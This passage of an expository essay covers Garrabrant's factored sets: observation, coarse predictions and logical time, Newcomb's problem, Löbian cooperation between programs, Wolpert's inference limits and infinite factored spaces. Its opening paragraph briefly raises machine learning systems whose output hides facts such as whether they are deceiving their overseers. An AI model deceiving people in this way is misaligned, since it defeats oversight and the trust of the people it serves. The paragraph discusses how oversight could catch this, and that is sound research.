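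The essay also applies the idea to oversight of machine learning systems. A system's output may leave out facts that the system used and that people care about, such as whether the system is deceiving them. Garrabrant would like the system to add notes to its output until nothing else in the output's history matters to what people care about. A commenter objected that a complete record of the computation would meet this standard but be unreadable. Garrabrant agreed and said the requirement should apply to people's understanding of the output.

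### Coins, roofs and agents

The definitions apply to any partition, including those that nobody would call agents. For example, a coin lying in a drawer counts as observing rain, because it doesn't affect the weather and makes no difference to the outcome W on dry days. Both conditions for observing an event require an absence of influence, so a coin that influences nothing meets them. A third condition, that the partition must make a difference to W when the event occurs, would exclude the coin.

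The three conditions would not exclude a hole in a roof. Suppose the factors are the weather and whether the roof has a hole, and W records the weather and whether the floor gets wet. The hole does not affect the weather, and it affects whether the floor gets wet only when it rains. Whether the roof has a hole therefore counts as observing rain under all three conditions.

This is useful to a householder deciding whether to mend the roof, although it sounds absurd. Setting aside the cost of the repair, the householder can compare the options as if rain were certain, because a hole matters only if it rains. The calculation that justified the agent's plan for rain also justifies this reasoning. Whether the roof has a hole is just a fact about the house until someone considers mending it, when it becomes a choice, but the definition gives the same answer in both cases. This helps an embedded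 agent, which may have to reason about parts of itself or its surroundings before knowing which of them it controls.

The example also shows that "observe" is a misleading name, because the definition describes what someone can safely assume when choosing, even if no one has perceived anything. The householder need not know whether it will rain, and no information about the weather has to reach the roof. The definition also leaves out most of what distinguishes an agent from a roof, above all that an agent chooses an option because of its expected consequences.

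Most of the agency left in the definitions is in W, the partition of everything the agent cares about. A roof cares about nothing, so someone else has to supply W before the roof can observe anything. Suppose the householder also wants to sell the house, and buyers pay more for a sound roof in any weather. W must then include the price, which depends on the hole even in dry weather. As a result, the hole no longer observes rain, although neither the roof nor the weather has changed.

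## Coarse predictions that come before the choice

An agent chooses by predicting what will follow. A Go player expects a move to win a corner of the board, plays the move for that reason, and then wins the corner. On AXRP, Daniel Filan used Go to show why this is awkward for causal graphs. If the player's expectation is a less detailed version of what happens, it is a function of what happens, so the graph needs an arrow from the outcome to the expectation. It also needs an arrow from the expectation to the move and another from the move to the outcome:

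outcome → expectation → move → outcome

Causal graphs do not allow loops. Garrabrant told Filan that the goal of getting rid of loops like this one had driven much of his research for at least three years. People working on decision theory had considered graphs that contain loops. Garrabrant came to hope that nobody would need such graphs, because many loops come from confusing a variable with a coarse copy of it.

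### The proposal

Garrabrant explained this hope in MIRI's *Saving Time*, a post on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from May 2021, a few days before he introduced factored sets. He proposes that a coarse description of something can come at a different time from a detailed description of the same thing. He has three cases in mind:

| Case | Coarse object | What comes after it |
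|---|---|---|
| An agent that plans | The agent's model of the consequences | The act, and then the actual consequences |
| Newcomb's problem | A model of the agent's act | The filling of the boxes |
| Two programs that cooperate by proof | A proof that they cooperate | The step-by-step runs of the programs |

Garrabrant also considers a simpler answer, accepting several orders in time. Someone who simulated Newcomb's problem atom by atom would find that the boxes are filled before the agent decides. But those atoms make up an agent, and the agent should not decide as though it could change nothing. One could say that the filling comes first in the order of physics and the decision comes first in the agent's order, which he calls "logical" time.

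Garrabrant thinks there are several orders, but that this does not remove every loop. When two programs cooperate because each can prove that the other will, each one's cooperation in some sense causes the other's. Giving each program its own order would hide this loop, which he thinks is an important part of the case. He also isn't sure which order would belong to which program.

Some loops are harmless because they disappear when the model has a separate variable for each moment. For example, a heater warms a room, and the room's temperature controls the heater. The MIRI post mentions this kind of feedback and points out that the version with a loop can still be a useful summary.

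### Why a coarser partition is never later

In a factored set, the proposal has a theorem behind it, which Garrabrant proves in his paper on temporal inference. If X is coarser than Y, then X is before Y. The proof is short:

1. The history of Y settles which part of Y the world is in.
2. The part of Y determines the part of X, so the history of Y settles X too.
3. Every set of factors that settles X contains the history of X.
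4. The history of Y therefore contains the history of X, which is what "X is before Y" means.

However, the theorem shows only that a coarse partition is never later than the fine one. The two may have the same history, in which case neither is strictly before the other. To break the Go player's loop, the expectation has to come strictly before the move, so it must depend on fewer factors than the move does.

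A coarse prediction can still depend on many things, so it may not come before the choice. In the Game of Life, whether a particular cell is alive after ten steps is a yes-or-no question, but the answer can depend on up to 441 cells of the starting grid. Nearly all partitions of a set with three two-valued factors depend on all three factors, so they are no earlier than the full description of the world. An agent that wants an early prediction therefore has to find one of the few coarse questions whose answers depend on only a few factors.

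### The arrow in a causal graph

When one variable exactly determines another, users of causal graphs normally draw the arrow from the first to the second. The arrow therefore goes from the detailed description to the coarse one, for example from the temperatures of several rooms to their average. All three of Garrabrant's cases need the opposite order, with the coarse description before the detailed one.

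A modeller could leave out that arrow and start with the coarse variable:

expectation → move → outcome

The MIRI post explains why this does not work either. The modeller can add a copy of the expectation, computed from the outcome. The copy always agrees with the original, so it adds no new possibilities:

expectation → move → outcome → copy

As with any exact copy, nothing prevents the modeller from swapping the two, which would put the expectation after the outcome.

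If variables are partitions, the expectation and the copy are one partition with one history, so there are not two variables to swap. This has a drawback when the copy is a physical object, such as a scorer's note about who won the corner. If the note always agrees with the player's expectation, it has the same place in the order as the expectation, even though the scorer wrote it after the game. Avoiding this result requires adding worlds in which the scorer makes a mistake, as with the two calculators.

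### A model with three factors

A small model, which is not one of Garrabrant's own, shows how the order works and what it costs. It has three factors, b1, b2 and b3, each with the values 0 and 1, so there are eight worlds. The rest of the model is as follows:

- The prediction M is b1, which is 1 if the player wins the corner and 0 if not.
- The act A depends on b1 and b2. If b2 is 0, the player makes a high move when M is 1 and a low move when M is 0. If b2 is 1, the player does the reverse.
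- The full outcome W depends on all three factors, with b3 settling how the opponent replies.

The history of M is {b1}, the history of A is {b1, b2}, and the history of W is {b1, b2, b3}. M is therefore strictly before A, and A is strictly before W. M is also a coarse-graining of W, since anyone who knows everything that happened knows who won the corner. This ordering has no loop because no set is a strict subset of itself.

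To find out what the player controls, we can change one factor at a time and keep the other two fixed:

| Factor changed | Prediction M | Act A | Full outcome W |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | changes | changes | changes |
| b2 | stays the same | changes | changes |
| b3 | stays the same | stays the same | changes |

Changing b2 changes the player's move but not who wins the corner, so the move can't affect what the player predicted. The player still has some influence on the details of the game, but no reason to choose a move in order to win the corner.

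This would happen in any model where the prediction comes strictly before the act. If the act changes while everything in the prediction's history stays the same, the prediction stays the same too. That is part of what "before" means, so choosing better functions would not restore the player's control.

The move can still be good evidence about the corner. Suppose b1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and b2 is 1 with probability 0.1. A player who makes the high move wins the corner with probability 0.9, and one who makes the low move wins it with probability 0.1. The old dispute between evidential and causal decision theory therefore remains, even though the loop is gone. Evidential decision theory recommends the high move to a player who wants the corner, while a causal decision theorist who can change only b2 has no preference.

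### Predicting what would happen

Real players want to know what would happen if they made each move, and such conditional predictions do not have this drawback. Suppose one factor determines whether the high move would win the corner, a second determines whether the low move would, and a third determines whether the player is paying attention. The player makes the high move if they are paying attention and only the high move would win. Otherwise, they make the low move.

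The two conditional predictions come before the move, because the move depends on both of them and on the player's attention. If the high move is the only one that would win, an attentive player wins the corner and an inattentive one loses it. Changing the player's attention therefore changes the move and the result but not the predictions, so the player has control without there being a loop.

But a causal graph can represent this equally well, with arrows from the conditional predictions to the move and from both the predictions and the move to the result. The graph needs no arrow back from the result, because a fact about what each move would achieve is not a coarse version of what actually happens. Ordinary planning is thus a weak argument for Garrabrant's proposal, which matters more when something predicts what an agent will actually do.

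### Newcomb's problem

With new labels, the three-factor model describes Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. b1 is the agent's disposition, which the predictor reads perfectly, and b2 is a slip that makes the agent act against its disposition one time in 100. M is the forecast and A is the choice. The two-boxer argues that changing b2 changes the choice but not the money in the opaque box. The one-boxer is thinking of a change to b1, which changes the forecast, the choice and the money. The order of the partitions does not determine whether choosing means changing b1 or changing b2.

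The forecast in this model can only be a coarse version of something more detailed, such as a full description of the agent that includes its disposition. It is not a coarse version of the choice, because the choice has only two parts. The only partitions equal to or coarser than the choice are therefore the choice itself and the one-part partition, and a forecast that is sometimes wrong is neither.

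If the predictor is perfect, the forecast and the number of boxes the agent takes are the same partition, so the forecast loses no detail. Filan asked on AXRP what extra information the actual choice could then contain. Garrabrant did not claim there was any. In his view, this version involves a single point in logical time and only feels like a loop because logical time and physical time run in different directions.

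A coarse object can still come strictly before the act if the act is described in more detail. Suppose another factor settles which hand the agent uses. How the boxes are filled depends only on how many boxes the agent takes, while the full movement also depends on the hand. The filling then comes strictly before the full movement, as in physical time, but at the same point as the decision about how many boxes to take. This gives one-boxers a consistent picture, and two-boxers already had one, in which the agent's character causes both the forecast and the choice.

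Garrabrant thinks that abstraction becomes necessary when the agent can see the prediction in advance, for example by partly simulating the predictor. The prediction is then part of the computation it describes. It must leave something out, because a full record of that computation would have to contain itself along with every other step.

Even a prediction as small as "one box", which fits easily inside the agent, can fail, because a contrary agent can read it and take both boxes. Garrabrant mentions this possibility too, but partitions don't help much with it. If the agent always does the opposite of the forecast, only worlds 1 and 2 remain, and the choice and the forecast are both the partition {1}, {2}. They are also identical to each other when the predictor is always right. Whether a prediction is correct depends on what the parts stand for, which a partition does not specify.

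### Two programs that cooperate by proof

In an open-source prisoner's dilemma, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each program's decision seems to require the other's to come first, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation.

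Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, breaks the tie. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Here P is the statement that both programs cooperate, and the argument has three steps:

1. If P is provable, each program finds a proof and cooperates, so P is true.
2. The formal system can verify step 1 from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
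3. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both of them cooperate.

This is the Löbian handshake. It requires both programs to search long enough to find the proof.

Garrabrant's coarse object is the proof, and the detailed objects are the traces, the complete records of what each program does as it runs. One can model this as a factored set with a factor p for whether the proof exists and factors t1 and t2 for the remaining details of each run. The existence of the proof has the history {p}, and the traces have the histories {p, t1} and {p, t2}. The proof is strictly before both traces, and neither trace is before the other, so the traces have a common source instead of forming a loop. Given p, the two traces are orthogonal.

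Whether the first program cooperates also depends only on p, and the same is true of the second. These two questions and the question of whether the proof exists are the same partition. The claim that each program's cooperation causes the other's therefore becomes the claim that a partition is before itself, which is true of every partition and does not create a loop.

The model has two weaknesses. One is that the proof exists as a matter of mathematics, and therefore in every possible world. If S contains only possible worlds, p has one part and cannot be a factor. For p to be a factor, S must also include worlds in which a provable statement has no proof, just as uncertainty about the total of a bill required worlds in which the sum is wrong.

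The other weakness is that p could equally well be a coin that both programs look at. The programs cooperate because of the argument from Löb's theorem, in which each program's behaviour depends on what the other can prove, but the model leaves this out. Someone has to work out separately that the programs cooperate and then write down p. The factored set gives a consistent order to the result, but it omits the mutual dependence that Garrabrant wanted to keep.

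### Predictions that can be wrong

The theorem about coarse partitions applies only if the prediction is an exact function of what happens. On AXRP, Garrabrant agreed with Filan that guesses can be wrong. But he said the relationship is sometimes exact, as when the same algorithm runs in two places, and in other cases, as with the two calculators, it can be treated as exact in a high-level model.

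He also conceded that a noisy approximation of what happens does not get an arrow to the outcome, whereas an exact coarse description does. He prefers to give up graphs, but said that if he had to use one, he would at least connect the model and the real events with an undirected line to represent a logical rather than causal connection.

The concession weakens the case for the proposal. If a prediction can be wrong, it is a different variable from the event it predicts. The graph then needs no arrow from the event to the prediction, and the loop that Filan described doesn't arise:

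prediction → act → event

If the prediction can't be wrong, it is a coarse version of the event, and the loop arises. But placing the prediction strictly before the act then means that the act can't affect what the agent predicted. Garrabrant's device is therefore necessary only in cases where it has this drawback.

A defender can answer that an agent with a simple model may treat its predictions as certain even though they are not. Its model would then contain the loop, and the agent would benefit from a consistent way of removing it. This is a fair point, since embedded agents have to use coarse models. But the model would still imply that the agent's acts cannot affect what it predicts, which would usually be false.

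### Where logical time comes from

The MIRI post names two problems with logical time: it seems to produce loops, and nobody understands where it comes from or how to learn it. Garrabrant set aside the problem of its source and worked on the loops.

Factored sets give part of an answer. Garrabrant and colleagues call the order "structural time" and explain it by imagining that the factors' values become known one after another. If X is before Y, then X is always settled no later than Y, whatever order the factors come in. In the Go model, for example, the prediction is settled as soon as b1 is known, while the move is usually settled only once b2 is known as well. This explains what the order means for a given set of factors, but not which factors are right.

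Statistics can sometimes help show whether the choice comes before the forecast. Suppose an agent takes one box 60 per cent of the time, and the predictor is right 99 times in 100 whichever the agent chooses. The accuracy of the forecast is then independent of the choice but not of the forecast itself, because forecasts of one-boxing are right 99.3 per cent of the time and forecasts of two-boxing 98.5 per cent. Garrabrant's proof about number, colour and grue applies here, with the choice as number, the accuracy as colour and the forecast as grue. If the independence is not a coincidence, the choice is strictly before the forecast.

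The opposite order follows if the predictor reads the agent's disposition perfectly but the agent sometimes slips, with slips equally common for both dispositions. The forecast is then independent of its accuracy but the choice is not, so the forecast is strictly before the choice. In effect, the order depends on whether mistakes come from the predictor or from the agent, which is encouraging because this is a real difference between the two situations.

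This difference probably should not decide how many boxes to take, though. The predictor is right about 99 times in 100 in both situations, and the boxes are already full or empty when the agent chooses. The evidence can also disappear, because equal probabilities make the order undetectable, as they did with the coloured symbols, and a perfect predictor makes no mistakes to learn from.

The 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues is the most developed account of this order. It leaves aside the philosophical case for calling the order "time", and its main results are about independence, not decisions. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to carry out the programme of *Saving Time* for agents.

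### Two orders in one model

Garrabrant hopes to rescue the idea that "agency is time travel" by using conditional time. X is before Y given an event E if the history of Y given E contains the history of X given E.

His example of the drive to the shop and the meal does work in a small model that he did not give. The factors are whether the person is hungry, whether the fridge is full, and whether the shop is open. A hungry person with an empty fridge drives to the shop without knowing whether it is open.

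| Hungry? | Fridge | Shop | Drives? | Eats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Full | Open | No | Yes |
| Yes | Full | Shut | No | Yes |
| Yes | Empty | Open | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Empty | Shut | Yes | No |
| No | Either | Either | No | No |

Whether the person drives depends on hunger and the fridge. Whether they eat depends on hunger, the fridge and the shop, so the drive is strictly before the meal, as in physical time. But given that the shop is open, a hungry person eats whether the fridge is full or not. The meal now depends only on hunger, while the drive still depends on hunger and the fridge, so the meal is strictly before the drive.

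This reversal captures how agents vary their means to reach the same end, but it also applies to simpler systems. Given that a heater works, the temperature of a room may depend only on the thermostat's setting, while the heater's power use depends on the setting and the weather. Defining agents by this reversal would therefore require counting the heating system as an agent or adding a further condition.

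The reversal also has the same drawback as the prediction in the Go model. With the shop open, changing whether the fridge is empty changes whether the person drives but never whether they eat. The model has no world in which a hungry person with an empty fridge stays at home, so it cannot show that they eat because they drive. Suppose we add a fourth factor for whether the person is willing to drive. Given that the shop is open, the drive and the meal then both depend on hunger, the fridge and willingness. The person now controls whether they eat, but the meal is no longer strictly before the drive.

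## Whether an agent inside the world can hold the set of worlds

Garrabrant's design doesn't require a given list of variables, but someone still has to supply S, the set of worlds. In the examples so far, a modeller outside those worlds listed all four, eight or 120 of them. An embedded agent can't do that because it is inside the world it models. How much this matters depends on who is using the model and for what.

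In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant separated inferring order in time, which needs data from many repetitions, from applications to embedded agents. For these he mostly had modelling in mind, with factored sets in place of the graphs that people draw of agents. The benefits claimed for the design divide up as follows:

| Benefit | Who has to hold S |
|---|---|
| Inferring order from repeated trials | A statistician, and only for the trial's outcomes |
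| Describing observation and sub-agents for any partition | A theorist describing the agent |
| Removing loops between a prediction and an act | A theorist, or the agent if it plans with the model |
| Questioning and revising one's own variables | The agent |
| Working out what follows from one's own options | The agent |

A theorist can work with a toy set of worlds S, just as users of causal graphs work with toy graphs. But the argument against taking variables as given was that an embedded agent should be able to revise its own list of variables, and a theorist's toy model does not help the agent do that.

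### Storing the worlds

Three hundred yes-or-no facts allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ worlds, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent could not list them all, but it could store 300 factors and treat the set of worlds S as all their combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues define a factored space as a product of finite sets like this.

However, an agent that stores factors has started from a list of variables. To question that list, the agent would have to compare it with other factorizations of the same worlds, and nearly all of those are too irregular to describe much more briefly than by listing the worlds. Storing S therefore takes little memory only after someone has divided it into factors.

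One reply is that the agent needs only a few coarse partitions, such as whether it will rain and whether it has an umbrella. Savage called such a restricted problem a "small world". The agent can specify its partitions without S by taking events as basic. A partition is then a list of possible events, exactly one of which must happen. X is finer than Y if each event in X implies an event in Y, and their common refinement consists of the possible combinations of one event from X and one from Y.

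Orthogonality is harder to recover. Suppose a detailed model has three bits as factors. Let X be whether the first and third bits differ, and let Y be whether the second and third differ. All four combinations of answers can occur, so an agent that considers only X and Y can build a four-world model with X and Y as its factors, which makes them orthogonal in that model. They are not orthogonal in the detailed model, because both depend on the third bit. The agent can ask coarse questions without the detailed worlds, but whether those questions are orthogonal depends on details it has left out.

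Garrabrant's inference method guards against this mistake by searching through every larger model that fits, which would be hard for a small agent.

### Logical omniscience and logical causality

An agent that reasons with a set of consistent worlds would also have to know too much logic. If some axioms are true in every world in S, so are all their consequences, and the agent gives every theorem that follows from them a probability of one. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Real agents don't have it and can, for example, know the rules of arithmetic without knowing every sum.

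The earlier remedy was to add impossible worlds, but it is unclear which to add. If S contains every way of labelling sentences true or false, nothing in the model connects "A and B" with A. A compromise is to include every labelling the agent has not yet refuted and remove labellings as its proofs rule them out.

Removing worlds can destroy the factorization. Suppose a set of four worlds has two factors, the truth of A and the truth of B. If the agent proves that A implies B, it removes the world where A is true and B is false. Because three is prime, the remaining three worlds have only one factorization, with a single factor. Every question with more than one answer now has that factor as its entire history.

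The agent does better to keep all four worlds in S and condition on the three that remain. The conditional histories of A and B then each contain both factors, so the two sentences are no longer orthogonal, and any other factors in the model are unaffected. But S then contains every world the agent had not ruled out when it started, including worlds that could never have happened.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and several colleagues published in 2016, is a way to put probabilities on such a set. It gives each mathematical sentence a probability and keeps revising it. The probabilities must not allow any efficient betting strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

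One of the first uses Garrabrant and his colleagues considered was inferring logical causality, meaning which logical facts come before which others. This would help in Newcomb's problem if the agent is a program, since both the forecast and the choice depend on the program's output, which is a mathematical fact. They considered using Pearl's method, but Garrabrant now thinks that was bound to fail because so many logical sentences determine one another.

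Factored sets allow for such sentences, but four equally likely worlds are still an obstacle. For example, an agent that cannot compute two distant digits of π will think each is equally likely to be odd or even, and that their parities are equally likely to match or differ. All four combinations of parities are then equally likely. Garrabrant expects this pattern to occur many times in logical induction, at least approximately. He considers factored sets closer to the goal than Pearl's framework but "still far from ready".

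### Wolpert's inference devices

A theorist who holds the set of worlds can prove limits on what anything inside those worlds can know. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) starts with the set U of all complete histories of the universe that are consistent with the laws of physics. An observer is part of the universe, so its state at any moment is a function of which history in U is actual.

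Wolpert defines an inference device as a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's configuration, including which yes-or-no question it is to answer. The conclusion function Y gives the device's answer, which must be "yes" in some worlds and "no" in others. The device infers a function Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to γ?" in every world where X = x.

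The definition doesn't involve time, so it covers observing the present, predicting the future and remembering the past. It also applies regardless of how the device works.

No device can infer every function. Let Γ be "yes" in the worlds where the device answers "no", and "no" where it answers "yes". The device is then wrong about Γ in every world, whatever its setup. In a deterministic universe, Γ can be a question about the future. For example, a computer that displays its answer at noon could be asked whether the universe this evening will be outside the set of states that follow from a noon display of "yes". If the computer displays "yes", the correct answer is "no", and vice versa. Unlimited computing power would not help, nor would giving the computer the correct answer in advance.

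That example depends on a question designed to defeat one particular device. Wolpert's theorem about two devices is more general. He calls two devices distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other, and proves that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other's conclusions:

1. If device 1 infers device 2, it has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is device 2's answer yes?". With this setup, the two devices always give the same answer.
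2. If device 2 infers device 1, it has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is device 1's answer no?". With this setup, they always give opposite answers.
3. The devices are distinguishable, so some world has both setups. In that world, the two answers would have to be both the same and opposite.

Wolpert illustrates the theorem with a grid of particles. The smallest version works just as well with two machines, each of which has a switch and a light that means "yes" when it is on:

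| | Bob's switch at 1 | Bob's switch at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's switch at 1 | Both lights on | Both lights off |
| Alice's switch at 2 | Only Alice's light on | Only Bob's light on |

When Alice's switch is at 1, her light is the correct answer to "Is Bob's light on?". When it is at 2, her light is the correct answer to "Is Bob's light off?", so her machine infers his. Bob's machine can't infer hers, because in each column the lights match in one row and differ in the other.

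The definition is lenient because it allows Alice's machine to partly control what it is supposed to infer. If Bob's switch stays where it is, moving Alice's switch changes Bob's light. Even under this lenient definition, mutual inference is impossible.

Devices that are not distinguishable can sometimes infer each other. Wolpert also defines strong inference, in which one device can force the other into any chosen setup and still answer correctly about the other's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates this result.

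Wolpert defines finer and coarser partitions in the same way as Garrabrant, but his theorems also depend on how the parts are labeled, which a partition leaves out. A device's answer and its opposite make the same partition, and someone who knows that a device is always wrong can learn the truth by reversing its answers. The theorems therefore limit what a device can answer correctly, but not necessarily the information its answers carry. The function a device must get wrong is the opposite of its own answer, so under variable non-realism the two are the same variable.

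Wolpert's results do not require the device to represent U, the set of complete worlds, because only the theorist uses it. This is a good use for such a set, but it doesn't show that an agent could reason with one.

### Infinite sets of worlds

Garrabrant left infinite factored sets out of his paper, although he suspected that the theory would be interesting and important. One reason to want them is to model physics in continuous time, where there is always another moment between a cause and its effect, so it is hard to say which causes are direct. Garrabrant's notion of "before" does not depend on direct causes, and he hoped that it would extend to this case.

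Suppose an agent can press a button on any day, forever. Each world is an infinite string of bits, with a 1 for each day the agent presses the button, and the factors are the separate days. This setup has two problems.

The fundamental theorem fails for the questions "Is the string all zeros?" and "Is it all ones?" when the string is infinite. If the bits are independent, the probability of all zeros is the product of the probabilities that each bit is 0, which can be positive only if those probabilities approach one. Likewise, all ones can have a positive probability only if the probability of a 1 approaches one. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one of the strings has probability zero. The question about that string is then independent of everything, so the two questions are independent in every distribution where the bits are independent. But neither question can be settled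 without every bit, so their histories are identical and they are not orthogonal.

History can also be undefined. The bits from day 1,000 onwards settle whether the agent presses the button on only finitely many days, and so do the bits from day 1,000,000 onwards. No bit belongs to every set that settles this, so there is no smallest such set.

One could define the history as the intersection of all those sets. The question about finitely many days would then have an empty history and be orthogonal to itself, like a constant. This agrees with Kolmogorov's zero-one law, under which the answer has probability zero or one whenever the bits are independent. Garrabrant still dislikes the definition, because the bits in a history would no longer determine the answer. He was more hopeful about merging the factors into finitely many groups and calling two partitions orthogonal if they are orthogonal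 under some such grouping.

According to *Countably Factored Spaces*, a 2021 follow-up to Garrabrant's work, Daniel Filan generalized all the results to countable sets of worlds with finitely many factors. The follow-up itself allows countably many factors but considers only "nice" partitions, which respect a notion of closeness between worlds. Every nice partition has a history. The follow-up proves that orthogonality implies independence but leaves the converse open.

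A major drawback of allowing only nice partitions is that a coarse-graining of an admissible variable can be inadmissible, so this version no longer treats every coarse-graining alike. For strings of bits, a yes-or-no question is nice only if finitely many bits settle it, which rules out "Does the agent ever press the button?". But "On which day, if any, does the agent first press it?" is nice, even though its answer determines whether the agent ever presses the button.

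Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, proves both directions of the theorem for any number of factors. The modeller chooses a reference distribution that makes the factors independent, and the theory covers only distributions that give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under the reference. A conditional history can differ between worlds because it can depend on the value of an infinitely detailed variable. The theorem is that X and Y are independent given Z in all the permitted distributions exactly when their conditional histories share no factor, except perhaps on a set of worlds with probability zero.

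This version handles both problem cases. At least one of "all zeros" and "all ones" has probability zero under the reference, so the question about it counts as a constant and has an empty history. The same is true of the question about finitely many days. But the modeller must decide in advance which events are negligible. If the reference assigns probability zero to taking the $5 bill, that option no longer affects any history.

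*A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Junhyung Park and colleagues, 2023) introduces causal spaces, which also allow infinitely many variables. A causal space starts with a product of components and a probability distribution. For each group of components, it then gives the probability of every event after those components are set to chosen values. The two axioms are that setting nothing leaves the original probabilities unchanged and that a component that is set has the chosen value.

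In the drug example, the components would be the treatment and the recovery. Setting the treatment changes the probability of recovery from 0.3 to 0.7, while setting the recovery leaves the probability of treatment unchanged. Causal spaces don't require inventing independent factors for what would have happened to each patient, and they also allow loops and continuous time.

Causal spaces assume more than factored sets do. Their components are a given list of variables, and the effects of interventions are part of the definition rather than inferred. An intervention can't target the average of two components unless that average is itself a component. A 2024 follow-up, *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, relates detailed and coarse descriptions through maps between separate spaces, much as causal abstraction does, but this doesn't help an agent that cannot list its worlds.

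### Events without worlds

The other option is to give up complete worlds. Jeffrey, who treated acts as propositions, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker based decision theory on an algebra of events, in which "and", "or" and "not" are basic operations that need not refer to sets of worlds. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* explains that this algebra is complete, which means that any collection of events, even an infinite one, has a disjunction and a conjunction. The algebra is also atomless, which means that every event except the impossible one can be made more specific, so there are no smallest events to serve as worlds.

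Infinitely many tosses of a fair coin give an example, if events that differ only by a probability of zero count as the same. The outcome of some further toss divides any event with a positive probability. A complete sequence of tosses has probability zero, so it counts as impossible.

Every event A except the impossible one has a positive probability P(A) and a desirability U(A). If A and B cannot both happen, then

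U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

In Newcomb's problem, for instance, taking one box might have a desirability of $990,000 and taking two boxes a desirability of $11,000. If the agent is equally likely to do either, the event that it takes one box or two has a desirability of $500,500, the average of the two. The agent can calculate this without evaluating a complete world.

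In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski argues for this approach and against the view that an agent's preferences are a computable function from complete physical worlds to numbers. On that view, if the agent cares about beauty, the function has to compute beauty from an arrangement of particles. Demski prefers to start from what the agent can think about, which makes tables and chairs as basic as quarks.

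His main example is a button that is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. No program can compute this value from a complete world, because a program reading an endless string of zeros never learns whether a 1 is still to come. But the agent only needs a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 for never, 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second, and so on:

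| Days without a press | Probability of never pressing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | −3.3 |
| 3 | 8/9 | −7.8 |

Each update is simple arithmetic, although the value of a complete world is uncomputable. An agent in this position would press the button at once.

A reviewer of the essay on LessWrong replied that the arithmetic is easy only because Demski chose a convenient distribution. Suppose someone picks a program at random, and the agent presses the button on the day corresponding to the step at which the program halts. The probability of any finite record of presses is computable, but the probability that the agent ever presses the button is not. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs preferences like these. Demski answered in the comments that he did not want to rule out preferences that people might really have.

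The reviewer's example is a serious problem for the Jeffrey-Bolker version, which requires exact probabilities. Demski's preferred version uses logical induction, where the agent's estimates only have to be hard to exploit. But Demski points out that if delay brings some real benefit, an agent of this kind may put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will eventually press it.

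The algebra is attractive for an embedded agent because it can include events such as "I will take one box" and "I will be confident of rain tomorrow", and because a finite partition is just a list of events. But it excludes everything to which the agent gives probability zero. An agent that is certain it will take the $10 bill never has to divide by zero, because taking the $5 is not an event it can evaluate. The problem of logical omniscience also remains, because the algebra treats logically equivalent sentences as one event.

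Marshall Stone proved in 1936 that any such algebra has the same structure as an algebra of subsets of some set, whose members behave like complete and consistent descriptions. A theorist can therefore easily reconstruct worlds and still talk about them, while the agent works with whichever events it has thought of.

The algebra doesn't supply a factorization either. In the coin example, we could replace the first toss with the question of whether the first two tosses match. The new question and the remaining tosses are independent, each of their outcomes has probability one half, and together they determine every event. Neither the algebra nor its probabilities show which description is more basic.
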